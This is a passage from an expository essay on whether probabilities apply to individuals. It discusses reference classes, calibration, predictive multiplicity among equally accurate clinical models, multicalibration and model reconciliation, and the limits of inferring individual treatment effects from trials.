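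Devanesan accepts that a doctor who knows only the group's rate should adopt it as her credence, but he objects that doctors almost always know more. The patient may also be diabetic, an athlete or taking a second drug. Two drugs with well-known separate effects may add to each other, cancel out or do harm in combination. Devanesan argues that if the doctor has no evidence about how they interact, she cannot rationally adopt any credence, even if she calls it "clinical judgment". Consistency alone is far too weak a standard, since a person can consistently be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow. He thinks the main task is to build a causal model of the patient's condition, which would provide an estimate of the patient's propensity that the doctor's credence could match.

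Fuller explains better what the 3% means, but he admits that part of the problem remains, because the credence he describes reflects a fact about the population rather than facts particular to the person. Devanesan is right that changing the interpretation doesn't produce a number for the diabetic athlete, but he goes too far in saying that no rational credence exists without evidence on the interaction. The doctor still has to decide whether to prescribe, and other doctors can check her judgments against outcomes, as Dawid suggests. That check works much better for common combinations than for rare ones.

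### When the number is out of reach

Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, argues that moral rules about imposing risk on others through ordinary activities like driving shouldn't depend on numerical estimates of individual risk. Many moral theories permit an activity only if the probability of harm, or the harm multiplied by its probability, is small enough. Burri asks how the owner of a Pit Bull could apply such a rule before taking the dog for a walk.

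In Burri's example, national records suggest about 0.00000137 accidents per hour of dog walking, or one in 730,000 hours. The dog, Faustus, belongs to a "dangerous" breed and lives in a crowded area, but he is good-natured, usually on a leash and has an experienced owner. The owner could research each of these factors, but that would take a lot of time and statistical skill. She could instead guess, multiplying by ten for the breed and by two for the crowds, then dividing by five for her experience and by two each for the dog's temper and the leash. These guesses cancel out, so she ends up with the national average. If the breed raises the risk a thousandfold, which Burri mentions as a possibility, her answer is 100 times too low. Or she could use the national average unadjusted, knowing that it ignores everything special about her and her dog. A rule that leaves her with these options gives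 little practical guidance.

Some philosophers would reply that a moral rule can be true even if it is hard to apply. Burri answers that the probability of harm often doesn't exist. She defines this probability as the credence that a careful, statistically expert reasoner would form on the available evidence. Such a reasoner would usually know of relevant factors that she had no data on, so she would decline to give a figure. It would then be indeterminate whether the owner may walk her dog, which is hard to believe of something so ordinary. Burri distinguishes this from the problem of choosing a reference class, because her reasoner knows which factors to include and lacks only the data on them.

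She thinks people should follow society's rules of due care, which are based on data about whole populations, and depart from them when their own case clearly calls for it. A retired police dog handler might reasonably skip a compulsory training course for new owners. A beginner who couldn't hold back an aggressive dog shouldn't get one, even if he could technically comply with the leash law.

Burri thinks her criticism extends to any decision under uncertainty, including those about one's own life, where it is less convincing. A patient must still decide about surgery if no one states a number, and may have no general rule to follow. But Burri is right that a precise figure is often unnecessary. She describes a dog owner, Lisa, whose circumstances all make her safer than average, so the average is an upper limit on her risk. Similarly, a woman who would want surgery at any risk above 40%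 doesn't need to know whether hers is 60% or 87%.

### One draw from a pack of cards

Even a frequency that is known exactly raises a puzzle when someone will act on it only once. In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce imagined a man who must draw a single card from one of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and one black, and the other has 25 black and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black card eternal misery. He should obviously draw from the mostly red pack.

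Peirce found this hard to explain because he understood a probability as the proportion of times that a certain kind of inference turns out true. A single case has no such proportion, and the man will be either right or wrong. If he picks the mostly red pack and draws the black card, knowing that such choices usually succeed will hardly console him. A lifetime of risks doesn't solve the problem, since it is also finite and may go badly throughout. Peirce concluded that a person can reason logically about chances only by identifying with an unlimited community. The man should choose as someone would who cared equally about everyone who might ever face such a choice.

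Cheng notes in *Peirce's Puzzle and Logical Sentiment* that W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam have both commented on Peirce's solution. The solution seems to give the man the wrong reason for choosing the mostly red pack. He is afraid for himself, and he would have just as much reason to prefer that pack if he were the last person alive.

A more recent dispute concerns the Monty Hall game, in which a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it and offers a switch. Players who switch win two-thirds of the time. Peter Baumann argued that such probabilities have no meaningful application to an individual game, so a person who plays once is not necessarily irrational to refuse. Levy (2006), in *Baumann on the Monty Hall problem and single-case probabilities*, replies that Baumann has misunderstood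 what justifies switching. The player can find a reason to switch within a single game. When she picks, she has no reason to favour any door, and switching wins if the prize is behind either of the two she didn't pick.

A similar argument supports choosing the mostly red pack. Suppose each pack is laid face down in a row. The man doesn't know where any card is, so rearranging the rows out of his sight makes no difference to him. We can therefore put the black pack's only red card first and the red pack's only black card last. Whichever position he points to, the red pack gives him at least as good a card as the black pack, because the two packs match in the first and last positions and the red pack is better in the other 24. The argument assumes only that the man treats all positions alike, and doesn't depend on repetition or other people.

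If recovery is all that matters, the same reasoning supports taking a drug when the recovery rate is 49% with it and 21% without it. The reasoning doesn't work once the drug has side effects, because going without will then be better in some of the matched positions. The patient must decide how large a chance of a small harm is worth accepting for a chance of a great benefit. The expected-utility rule settles this, but the rule needs a separate justification.

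### Ten decisions with an umbrella

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, offers a defence that applies to a finite series of decisions. He treats every probability as the output of a method that simplifies a situation and then calculates a number from the simplified description. Jolie's doctors described her as a woman with a particular mutation and, presumably, looked up a rate. In his view, it was right to call the 87% her risk, provided it was understood that the doctors' method had constructed the figure and that another method could have given a different one.

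Höltgen argues that such numbers are useful when they are calibrated on the right sets of events. He calls predictions calibrated on a set if their sum equals the number of events that occur. Five forecasts of a 20% chance of rain add up to 1, so they are calibrated if it rains on exactly one of the five days. Calibrated predictions give the number of events that will happen, but not which ones, and that is enough for someone who cares equally about each of them. He therefore requires calibration on sets of equal utility, meaning all the decisions in which the event would be worth the same to the person if it happened, and all those in which its absence would be worth the same.

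The proof takes only a few steps. For each decision, let *p* be the predicted probability of the event, let *y* be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and let *u*(1) and *u*(0) be the utilities in the two cases. The utility that the person actually receives is the sum, over all the decisions, of

*y* × *u*(1) + (1 − *y*) × *u*(0).

First, group the terms by utility, so that the total becomes each utility value multiplied by the number of times the person receives it. Second, use calibration to replace each of those counts with the corresponding sum of predictions. Third, return the terms to their original decisions. The total is now the sum of

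*p* × *u*(1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(0),

which is the sum of the expected utilities. If the predictions for two policies both meet the condition, the policy with the higher expected total will therefore also deliver the higher actual total.

Höltgen illustrates the condition with an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day reduces utility by 1 unit, getting wet without it reduces utility by 3, and the other two outcomes leave utility unchanged. Carrying it has the higher expected utility whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If it rains on one of five days with a 20% forecast and on three of five days with a 60% forecast, the forecasts are calibrated within each group.

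| Policy | Expected utility, five 20% days | Expected utility, five 60% days | Expected total | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it only on 60% days | −3 | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| Always carry it | −4 | −2 | −6 | −6 |
| Never carry it | −3 | −9 | −12 | −12 |
| Carry it only on 20% days | −4 | −9 | −13 | −13 |

The first policy, which follows the expected-utility rule, does best of the four. Carrying the umbrella on exactly the four wet days would have led to no losses, but nobody could tell from the forecasts which days those would be. Only perfect predictions would guarantee the right ranking of all 1,024 ways of making ten yes-or-no choices.

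Forecasts can be right on average and still lead to bad decisions. If three of the four wet days had been 20% days and only one had been a 60% day, the forecasts would still have added up to the number of wet days. But the first policy would have lost 13 instead of 5, much worse than always carrying the umbrella. Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. A forecaster who said 40% every day would be calibrated over the ten days, but anyone following the rule would carry the umbrella every day and lose 6.

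### Whether one life is long enough

Höltgen's theorem assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, and over ten days that depends heavily on luck. Suppose random devices decided the weather independently each day, with chances of exactly 20% on five days and 60% on the other five. Both groups would match their forecasts exactly only about 14% of the time. Höltgen shows that approximate calibration is enough for an approximately correct total, but over a short series the forecasts may not be even approximately calibrated.

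A good record gives some assurance about future predictions, and a longer record gives more. Höltgen considers a method whose predictions are too high or too low by 20 percentage points on average across a large population of cases. At most about 10% of samples of 200 cases would show an average error below five points. For samples of 500, the figure is at most 0.4%. By the same formula, it could be as high as 89% for samples of ten, so a good record that short gives hardly any assurance. These figures assume that past and future cases behave as if drawn from the same population.

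One person's life contains long series of small decisions with similar stakes, about weather, traffic or minor ailments. Following calibrated predictions for these should usually leave that particular person better off in total, not just people like them on average. Serious medical decisions are different. A patient may face only a few, each with different stakes, and a single one can matter more than a lifetime of small decisions. If no other decision has equal utility, the set contains one event, and only a prediction of 0% or 100% can be exactly calibrated on it. Jolie's 87% would have been off by 13 points if she had developed breast cancer and by 87 if she had not.

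Höltgen acknowledges that we can't expect calibration on so few decisions, such as the choice of treatment for breast cancer. He suggests judging the policy behind a choice instead of the single choice. He also thinks a method's good record gives some reason, even if a small one, to expect a low error on the next prediction. Someone facing a serious, one-time decision may reasonably choose more cautiously than they would by maximizing expected utility.

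A doctor who advises 500 women sees a long series of cases, while each woman has only her own. The developer of a system that advises millions is in the same position as the doctor. Höltgen notes this asymmetry and compares it to insurance. If the predictions are calibrated on the right sets, the doctor can be confident about the total benefit across her patients. But that total adds one woman's gain to another's loss, and the others don't compensate the woman who loses. Peirce's ideal reasoner, who cares equally about everyone in the same position, could accept the total as her own. A patient who cares mainly about her own survival still has reason to prefer better odds, but the doctor's long-run success doesn't guarantee that this patient will benefit.

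## When equally accurate models disagree about the same person

Models with equally good records can give the same patient different risks. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built five models from the records of 6,087 patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in a deep vein. Each model used the same six facts, including age, cancer and a blood test. Three of the models ranked patients equally well. For a random pair of patients, one with a clot and one without, each of the three had an 84% chance of giving the higher risk to the patient with the clot. Yet they gave one patient risks of 2.8%, 1.2% and 1.1%. Doctors commonly use a threshold of 2%, so this patient's care could depend on which model the clinic used.

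The model that gave 2.8% put every patient in the data above the threshold, so it would clear nobody. The model that gave 1.1% would clear 31% of the patients without a clot and miss about 2% of those with one. Better calibration would remove only some of this disagreement, because the models that gave 1.1% and 1.2% were both well calibrated and still classified some patients differently.

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called such cases the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Researchers now usually call this predictive multiplicity, which Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun defined formally in 2020. Their definition compares a baseline model that sorts people into "yes" and "no" with every model of the same type whose error rate is at most a small amount ε higher. A person's prediction shows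 multiplicity if any of those models classifies that person differently from the baseline.

### How often the answer depends on the model

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, isolated the effect of chance in training. They trained four kinds of neural network on five kinds of medical image, making 50 copies for each combination. The copies differed only in the random numbers that set the starting weights of the last layer. The accuracy of 998 of the 1,000 copies did not differ significantly from that of the best copy in their set. Even so, the 50 copies did not all agree on 1.2% of the images for one network reading blood cells, and on 50% for another reading breast ultrasound scans. A single differing copy was enough to count as disagreement. The disagreements were concentrated on particular images, and larger networks disagreed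 less when their size made them more accurate. Two models that give different diagnoses cannot both be right, so highly accurate models can disagree on only a few images.

Models built with different techniques can also disagree about the same person. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026), in *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, used five techniques to predict which of 4,377 covid-19 patients in Brazilian hospitals would die there. The five models ranked patients about equally well. All five were right about 66.5% of the test patients and all five were wrong about 11.5%. They disagreed about the other 22%.

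Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that similarly accurate models disagreed about individual prisoners far less often than in the theoretical worst case. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Using data on about 17,500 releases, they trained many simple scoring models with similar accuracy but different weights. The rate of disagreement varies by task, so a model's users have to measure it for their own.

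### Repairing a model one group at a time

One person's outcome can rarely show which of two models was right, because a 20% risk and a 40% risk are both compatible with falling ill and with staying well. But the outcomes of a large group can show that a model is wrong about that group, for example if it gives the members an average risk of 20% and 30% of them fall ill.

Multicalibration turns this check into a standard for models. Let *f* be a model's prediction for a person, and let *y* again be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The model is consistent with a group *S*, to within a tolerance ε, if

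|average of *f* in *S* − average of *y* in *S*| ≤ ε.

A model is multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is calibrated on every group in the collection. The groups may overlap, and they may depend on the model's own output, as with "women to whom the model gives 80%". Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, along with a method for achieving it.

Their method repairs the model one group at a time. It finds a group where the model fails the check, calculates the gap Δ (the group's observed rate minus the model's average prediction), and adds Δ to the prediction of everyone in the group. Emily's score of 8 was too high for women and too low for men, so one repair would lower the women's prediction from 80% to 67.5% and another would raise the men's to 92.5%.

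Each repair makes the model more accurate, as measured by squared error. This is the average of (*f* − *y*)², also known as the Brier score. A repair changes the squared error for one member of the group from (*f* − *y*)² to (*f* + Δ − *y*)², which is a change of

Δ² − 2Δ(*y* − *f*).

The method sets Δ to the average of *y* − *f* in the group, so the average change in squared error there is Δ² − 2Δ² = −Δ². If the group makes up a share μ of the population, the average squared error over the whole population falls by μΔ². For example, correcting predictions for 20% of people by 10 percentage points lowers it by 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002.

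Repairing a model's predictions for one group can make them less accurate for an overlapping group, so the method has to check every group again. The repairs must eventually end because each one lowers the squared error, which can't fall below zero. A model that starts with squared error *B* needs at most *B*/(με²) repairs if every repaired group has at least a share μ and a gap above ε. Roth and Tolbert explain that the amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups requires little extra data. Rare groups require a lot of data, because the method needs enough of their members to measure a rate.

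Two models can pass every check and still disagree about the same person. Suppose the checks cover only two groups, men and women, and 20% of each get heart disease. Half of each sex smoke, half have high cholesterol, and a quarter have both traits. Model A gives smokers a risk of 30% and everyone else 10%. Model B gives people with high cholesterol a risk of 30% and everyone else 10%. Both models average 20% for each sex, yet they differ by 20 percentage points for the half of the population with exactly one of the traits.

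### Using the disagreement as evidence

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, showed that the missing group can be found from the disagreement itself. They take everyone for whom the two models' predictions differ by more than ε and split them into two groups by which model gives the higher risk. Without this split, the differences could cancel out in the averages. In the example, Model A gives smokers with normal cholesterol a 30% risk and Model B gives them 10%. If 18% of them get heart disease, Model A is 12 points too high and Model B is 8 points too low. Both models can be repaired for this group in the way just described, and also for non-smokers with high cholesterol. The table shows the result after these four repairs, with invented rates for each quarter of the population.

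| Group | Observed rate | Model A before | Model B before | Both models after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers, normal cholesterol | 18% | 30% | 10% | 18% |
| Non-smokers, high cholesterol | 18% | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| Both traits | 42% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Neither trait | 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The models started with the same squared error, 0.150, and both end at about 0.145.

The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose the models differ by more than ε on at least a share α of the population.

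1. One of the two groups, "A higher" or "B higher", must contain at least half of these people, so its share is at least α/2.
2. Within that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε. The observed rate cannot be within ε/2 of both averages, so at least one model is off by ε/2 or more.
3. Repairing that model lowers its squared error by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.
4. If the models still differ by more than ε on a share α of people, the procedure starts again with the new predictions.

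The process must end because the two squared errors cannot fall below zero. It ends only when the share of people on whom the models differ by more than ε is smaller than α. If the errors start at *B*₁ and *B*₂, exact corrections would take at most 8(*B*₁ + *B*₂)/(αε²) rounds. The published limit is twice that because the procedure rounds its corrections.

In a worked case with initial squared errors of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert calculate that it takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 records to be 95% confident that the final models agree within 5 points on 95% of people. These figures show how the requirements scale but leave out constant factors. The 800 is 0.1/0.05³, whereas the bound in the 2023 theorem, which includes the constants, is 25,600 rounds. The 34,000 also depends on special techniques for using the same records in many rounds. With fresh records in every round, the figure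 is about 960,000.

The number of records the procedure needs does not depend on how many facts each record contains, because the procedure only measures averages in large groups defined by the two models together. Hardly any two people share the same detailed record, but the procedure never estimates a rate for each full description.

In practice the process can be quick. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the process 4,517 times on pairs of models trained on five public datasets. The models in each pair had similar accuracy but differed by more than 20 percentage points on at least 5% of people. Every run finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256, and the disagreement nearly always fell to zero. But the test counted two models as agreeing if they were within 20 points of each other,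 so a pair could pass while giving the same patient risks of 30% and 50%.

The theorem is compatible with the disagreements researchers keep finding between trained models. Training usually searches among models of one type, such as decision trees of limited depth, and the best few of that type may disagree. Repairs can produce a model outside that type. Model A, for example, began as a single question about smoking, and after its repairs it also depends on cholesterol.

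### A person on whom the models still differ

If models agree on 95% of people, they disagree on the other 5%, which is 50,000 people for a system that scores a million. Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, who is in that 5%. They admit they can say nothing about his true probability. They can promise only that few people are in his position, which makes it practical to treat them differently. An institution could send such cases to a panel of experts, or give Kasey the benefit of the doubt by using whichever prediction is better for him.

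Singh and Castillo tested a version of the second idea, giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the good models assigned, and found that this dealt effectively with arbitrary predictions. It suits a prisoner seeking parole, who would always prefer a lower score, but not a woman deciding on preventive surgery, since a figure that is too low could lead to her death and one that is too high could lead to a needless operation. She would do better to see both the low and high figures and find out whether her decision depends on the difference. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act already obliges providers of high-risk systems to explain how well those systems perform for specific individuals, and that measuring disagreement between models is a suitable way to do so.

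The remaining disagreement may also fall mostly on one kind of person. Roth and colleagues prove that, for a group that makes up a share μ of the population, the average predictions of the two final models differ by at most α/μ + ε. In Roth and Tolbert's worked case, this bound is 15 points for half the population but 55 points for a tenth of it, which is hardly a guarantee. A minority making up less than 5% of the population could consist entirely of people like Kasey.

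Two models can also agree about a person and both be wrong. Both models in the table give someone who smokes and has high cholesterol a 30% risk of heart disease, but 42% of such people get it. The procedure misses this error because it covers only people on whom the models differ. An ordinary calibration check would now reveal it, because everyone with a prediction of 30% has both traits. But Lockfisch and colleagues also found images that all 50 copies of a network misclassified, and comparing the copies could never reveal those mistakes.

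Checks of this kind cannot distinguish between some possibilities. Roth and colleagues imagine a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain, and another where God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so that each day's true chance is 0% or 100%. Records of past weather look the same in both. Two forecasters who always say 50% agree perfectly, but their agreement is no evidence about which world they live in. They have no reason to change their model unless another forecaster predicts new days more accurately, in which case they would have to admit that it was wrong.

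The prediction that models agree on for a person can also depend on the order in which the models are reconciled. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled a set of models one after another on one dataset, one order gave a final squared error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. Reconciling those two final models would make them agree, but the prediction for the person might then change again.

### Sampling people from a distribution

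Höltgen and Williamson accept the mathematics of reconciliation but object to its assumption that people are independent draws from a fixed probability distribution. In such a distribution, every possible record has a true rate of the outcome, which may be 0% or 100%, and the same record can turn up any number of times. Real people don't come back as new cases. If the records are detailed enough to make everyone unique, no amount of past data can guarantee better predictions for a newcomer with a unique record, even though the theorem requires no more data for detailed records than for simple ones. Höltgen and Williamson add that a fixed distribution comes with a fixed way of describing people, so the theorem assumes that one of the choices that made the reference class problem difficult has already been made.

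The best reply is that the argument doesn't have to assume a distribution. Roth and colleagues mention that theirs can be read as a large finite population in which everyone has the same chance of entering the sample. The repair and the four steps of the proof are then arithmetic on a list of people and their outcomes, and don't require anyone to have a true probability. The inference from the sample to the rest of the population also holds. Höltgen and Williamson themselves prove the kind of result it requires, for samples that include each person at most once. If the sample is large enough and the models are not too flexible, a model's error rate in the sample is close to its error rate among everyone else, for the vast majority of possible samples. The same kind of reasoning applies to reconciliation, because the procedure can produce only a limited number of different models.

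Under this reply, the theorem still holds but guarantees less. Roth and Tolbert say, using the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork's phrase, that the repairs "march toward truth". In a finite population of unique people, the only truth about each person is what eventually happens, and the repairs move the predictions closer to that on average, not for each person. The sample must also be drawn fairly from the population the predictions are for. A hospital that wants to advise next year's patients has no records of them yet. If those patients differ from earlier ones, two models reconciled on old records may disagree about more than 5% of the new patients, and the repairs may no longer make either model more accurate.

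## Why a treatment's effect on one person cannot be observed

Researchers can check a prediction about someone against what eventually happens to that person. They can't check a claim about a treatment's effect on someone this way, because they see only one of that person's two potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. One of his examples is a fourth grader who could spend a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. At the end of the year, researchers can see the child's test score after one programme, but not what the same child would have scored after the other.

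In everyday life, people get around the problem by making assumptions. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on is sure the room would otherwise have stayed dark, but would be less sure if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. Holland calls this the scientific solution. It assumes that one thing behaves the same way at different times, or that two things behave alike, so that one case can stand in for the other. His statistical solution instead estimates the average effect in a population, ideally by assigning the treatment at random. He warns that if the effects vary a lot, even a carefully estimated average "may be irrelevant" to the one person of interest.

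When the only outcomes are recovery and death, an average effect like 0.28 means the treatment did not have the same effect on everyone, so the average does not apply to every person.

### Four types of patient

When a treatment and its outcome both have two possible values, there are only four types of patient. For the man with the deadly disease, they are:

| Type | With the drug | Without the drug | Individual effect |
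|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | recovers | dies | +1 |
| Hurt | dies | recovers | −1 |
| Always recovers | recovers | recovers | 0 |
| Never recovers | dies | dies | 0 |

A trial doesn't show anyone's type, but it does limit how common each type can be. The people who recover with the drug are those it helps and those who always recover, so these two shares add up to 49%. The people who recover without it are those it would hurt and those who always recover, so these shares add up to 21%. All four shares add up to 100%. That makes three equations with four unknowns, which leaves one share free. If *t* is the share who always recover, then

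helped = 49% − *t*

hurt = 21% − *t*

never recovers = 30% + *t*.

No share can be negative, so *t* must lie between 0% and 21%. The drug therefore helps between 28% and 49% of such men and hurts between 0% and 21%. For any recovery rates *p* with treatment and *q* without it, *t* is at least the larger of 0 and *p* + *q* − 1, and at most the smaller of *p* and *q*.

These are the two extreme possibilities:

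| | Nobody hurt (*t* = 21%) | 21% hurt (*t* = 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 28% | 49% |
| Hurt | 0% | 21% |
| Always recovers | 21% | 0% |
| Never recovers | 51% | 30% |
| **Recovery rate with the drug** | 49% | 49% |
| **Recovery rate without it** | 21% | 21% |

We could not distinguish these columns even with a trial of a million men, because both produce identical results. The difference matters to anyone who thinks an adviser should give extra weight to possible harm.

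A man's type usually stays hidden even after the outcome is known. If he takes the drug and recovers, either it saved him or he would have recovered anyway. The chance that it saved him is 28/49, or 57%, if the drug harms no men, and 100% if it harms 21% of them. If he takes it and dies, the chance that he would have lived without it is between 0% and 21/51, or 41%.

### Predicting one person's effect

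A 95% prediction interval for an individual effect is a range that contains the effect for at least 95% of people. Since nobody knows the shares of the four types, a range is valid only if it does so for every set of shares that fits the trial. In the example, a range that left out −1 could be wrong for 21% of men, and one that left out +1 could be wrong for 49%. The only valid interval therefore runs from −1 to +1, which covers every possible effect.

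Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, prove that the interval must include both harm and benefit whenever the recovery rates with and without treatment both lie between 5% and 95%. The share of people hurt can be as large as the smaller of two rates, recovery without treatment and death with it. The share helped can be as large as the smaller of recovery with treatment and death without it. When all four of these rates are above 5%, the interval cannot exclude either harm or benefit. The proof takes the recovery rates as known exactly, so enrolling more patients would not change this result.

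A confidence interval for the average effect, by contrast, narrows as the trial grows. With 1,000 men in each arm, the 95% interval around the 28 points runs from about 24 to 32. With 100,000 in each arm, it runs from about 27.6 to 28.4. The prediction for one man remains "anything from harm to benefit" at both sizes.

The trial shows that the drug helps at least 28% of these men and hurts at most 21%, so Zhang and Richardson go too far when they describe trial data of this kind as "entirely uninformative" about individual effects. But the trial can't support a prediction about one man's effect with 95% confidence.

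Narrower intervals are possible when outcomes are nearly certain. If fewer than 5% of patients recover without treatment, the treatment can prevent recovery in fewer than 5%, so the interval runs only from 0 to +1. Predicting a benefit for each patient with 95% confidence would require a treatment that raises the recovery rate by at least 95 percentage points.

When recovery is rare in both arms, the confidence interval and the prediction interval can seem to conflict. Zhang and Richardson simulated a trial of 50,000 people in which treatment cured 3%, hurt 1% and made no difference to the rest. The estimated average effect was about 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 2.2, so the treatment clearly worked on average. Yet the 95% prediction interval contained only 0. Both intervals are correct, because the treatment made no difference to 96% of people.

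### What can narrow the limits

More facts about the patients can narrow these limits a great deal. Suppose half the men carry a certain gene. Of the carriers, 98% recover with the drug and 12% without it. Of the other men, none recover with the drug and 30% recover without it. The overall rates are still 49% and 21%, but we now know that the drug helps 86% to 88% of carriers and hurts at most 2% of them, and that it hurts exactly 30% of non-carriers. Across all the men, it helps 43% to 44% and hurts 15% to 16%. This works only if the trial recorded the gene and was large enough to give reliable rates for each group, which is difficult to achieve.

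Learning more about a person can also widen their prediction interval. In an invented trial by Zhang and Richardson, 95% of people with a certain trait recover with treatment and 5% without it. Treatment must therefore help at least 90% of them, and a 90% prediction interval for someone with the trait contains only +1 (benefit). A quarter of these people also have a second trait, and among them the rates are 80% and 20%. For someone with both traits, the 90% interval runs from −1 (harm) to +1. Zhang and Richardson ask whether anyone should base a decision on the narrower interval. It is surely the wrong basis for a decision about someone known to have both traits, because it reaches 90% only by including the other three-quarters of the group, all of whom benefit.

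Researchers can also combine a trial with a survey of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. In Mueller and Pearl's invented survey, 70 of every 100 men chose the drug and 49 of those 70 recovered, while 21 of the 30 who avoided it recovered. According to the trial, 49 of 100 men would recover if all of them took the drug. The men who chose it account for all 49 recoveries, so none of the 30 avoiders would have recovered with it. The trial also shows that only 21 of 100 would recover if nobody took it. The avoiders account for all 21, so none of the 70 takers would have recovered without it. The drug therefore helps 49 men and would hurt 21, as in the right-hand column of the table.

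The women in the same example have identical trial results but different survey results. Of every 100 women, 19 took the drug and recovered, 51 took it and died, 21 avoided it and recovered, and 9 avoided it and died. The same reasoning shows that all 30 avoiders would have recovered with the drug and that none of the takers would have recovered without it. This gives the left-hand column, where the drug hurts nobody. Most surveys would be less decisive. Dawid and Senn give an example in which the survey narrows the limits only to between 28% and 40% of people helped and between 0% and 12% hurt.

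The method assumes that the people in the trial and the survey are alike, including in the share who would choose the drug. Dawid and Senn find this even less plausible than the assumption that a trial's participants resemble patients at large. The method also assumes that people who choose a treatment respond to it as they would if a trial had assigned it to them. Dawid and Senn add that if these assumptions held, it would be better to find out which option the patient prefers. In the invented data, a man can recover only if he gets the option he prefers.

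Another approach is to assume that the treatment hurts nobody. This selects the left-hand column, so the drug helps exactly 28%. The assumption may be defensible for a harmless supplement, but it needs support from biology, because the trial results are equally consistent with the drug hurting 21%. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, discuss the weaker assumption that people who would recover without treatment are more likely than others to recover with it. They consider this assumption often reasonable. If the two outcomes were independent, 0.49 × 0.21, or about 10%, would recover with or without the drug. A positive connection raises that share, so the drug helps between 28% and 39% and hurts at most 11%. Even this weaker assumption fails for the men in the invented survey, because the drug would kill those who would recover without it.

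The most direct approach is to give one person both options in turn. Holland explains that this requires assuming that the person's response doesn't depend on when they receive each option, and that the first option doesn't affect their response to the second. Both assumptions can be reasonable for a drug that relieves chronic pain for a few hours, but a man who has recovered from a deadly disease, or died of it, can't then try the other treatment. Even when repetition is possible, one person's results may be too noisy to use. Dawid and Senn describe a study that gave each volunteer two versions of a drug, twice each, and measured how much reached the blood. It found no evidence that the difference between the versions varied from person to person, and the average over everyone was a better guide to each volunteer than that volunteer's own results.

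### Intervals for outcomes that vary by degree

Many outcomes, such as blood pressure, vary by degree, and so do a treatment's effects on them. Wu and Wang imagine ten people, of whom five gain 1 and five lose 0.8, so the average effect is 0.1. Treating all ten because the average is positive would leave half of them worse off.

*Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) presents a way to put a range around an individual effect. For example, to predict people's blood pressure without treatment, a researcher trains a model on some of a trial's untreated participants to give each person a likely range. She then checks the ranges against the other untreated participants' results and adjusts them all by the amount needed to cover about 95% of those results. If a new person is effectively a random draw from the same population, the adjusted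 range has at least a 95% chance of containing that person's untreated blood pressure. This holds even if the model is bad, although the ranges will then usually be wide.

For a participant in the trial, only one outcome is missing. Suppose a treated woman's blood pressure is 135 and the range for her untreated blood pressure is 130 to 160. The effect on her is between −25 and +5. For a new patient, both outcomes are missing. If the ranges are 120 to 150 with treatment and 130 to 160 without it, the effect is between −40 and +20. For this combined range to have 95% coverage, each of the two ranges it is built from must have 97.5% coverage.

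Lei and Candès also tried a shorter interval for new patients, using a model to extend the trial participants' intervals to them, but warned that this version has no guarantee. Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, give a simple case in which it covers only 75.5% of new patients instead of the intended 90%, however large the sample. The participants' intervals are too short for new patients because one of each participant's two outcomes is already known. Lei and Candès offer another version that has a guarantee but gives wider intervals.

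The guarantee is an average over people. A method could give correct intervals for everyone in 90% of the population and for only half of the other 10%, and still have 95% coverage overall. A patient in that 10% would get an interval labelled "95%" that had only a 50% chance of being right. Lei and Candès acknowledge this, and cite a proof that no method can guarantee useful intervals for every description of a patient without further assumptions about the data. In their simulations, though, coverage stayed fairly even across different kinds of people.

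The guarantee also depends on how people came to be treated. When treatment was not assigned at random, the treated and untreated groups differ, and plain conformal intervals are no longer valid, as *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) explains. Lei and Candès correct for this by weighting records according to how likely each kind of person was to get the treatment. The designers of a randomized trial know this probability, but in other studies researchers have to estimate it and assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

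Tao and colleagues prove that this last assumption is not enough, even if every kind of person had some chance of each option. Any method valid for all populations meeting these conditions would produce intervals of infinite average length. Part of the reason is that one can fill in the missing outcomes so that everyone's effect equals any chosen number, however large, without changing the observed records. Useful intervals therefore require further knowledge, such as the chances of treatment in a trial.

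### Whether both outcomes exist

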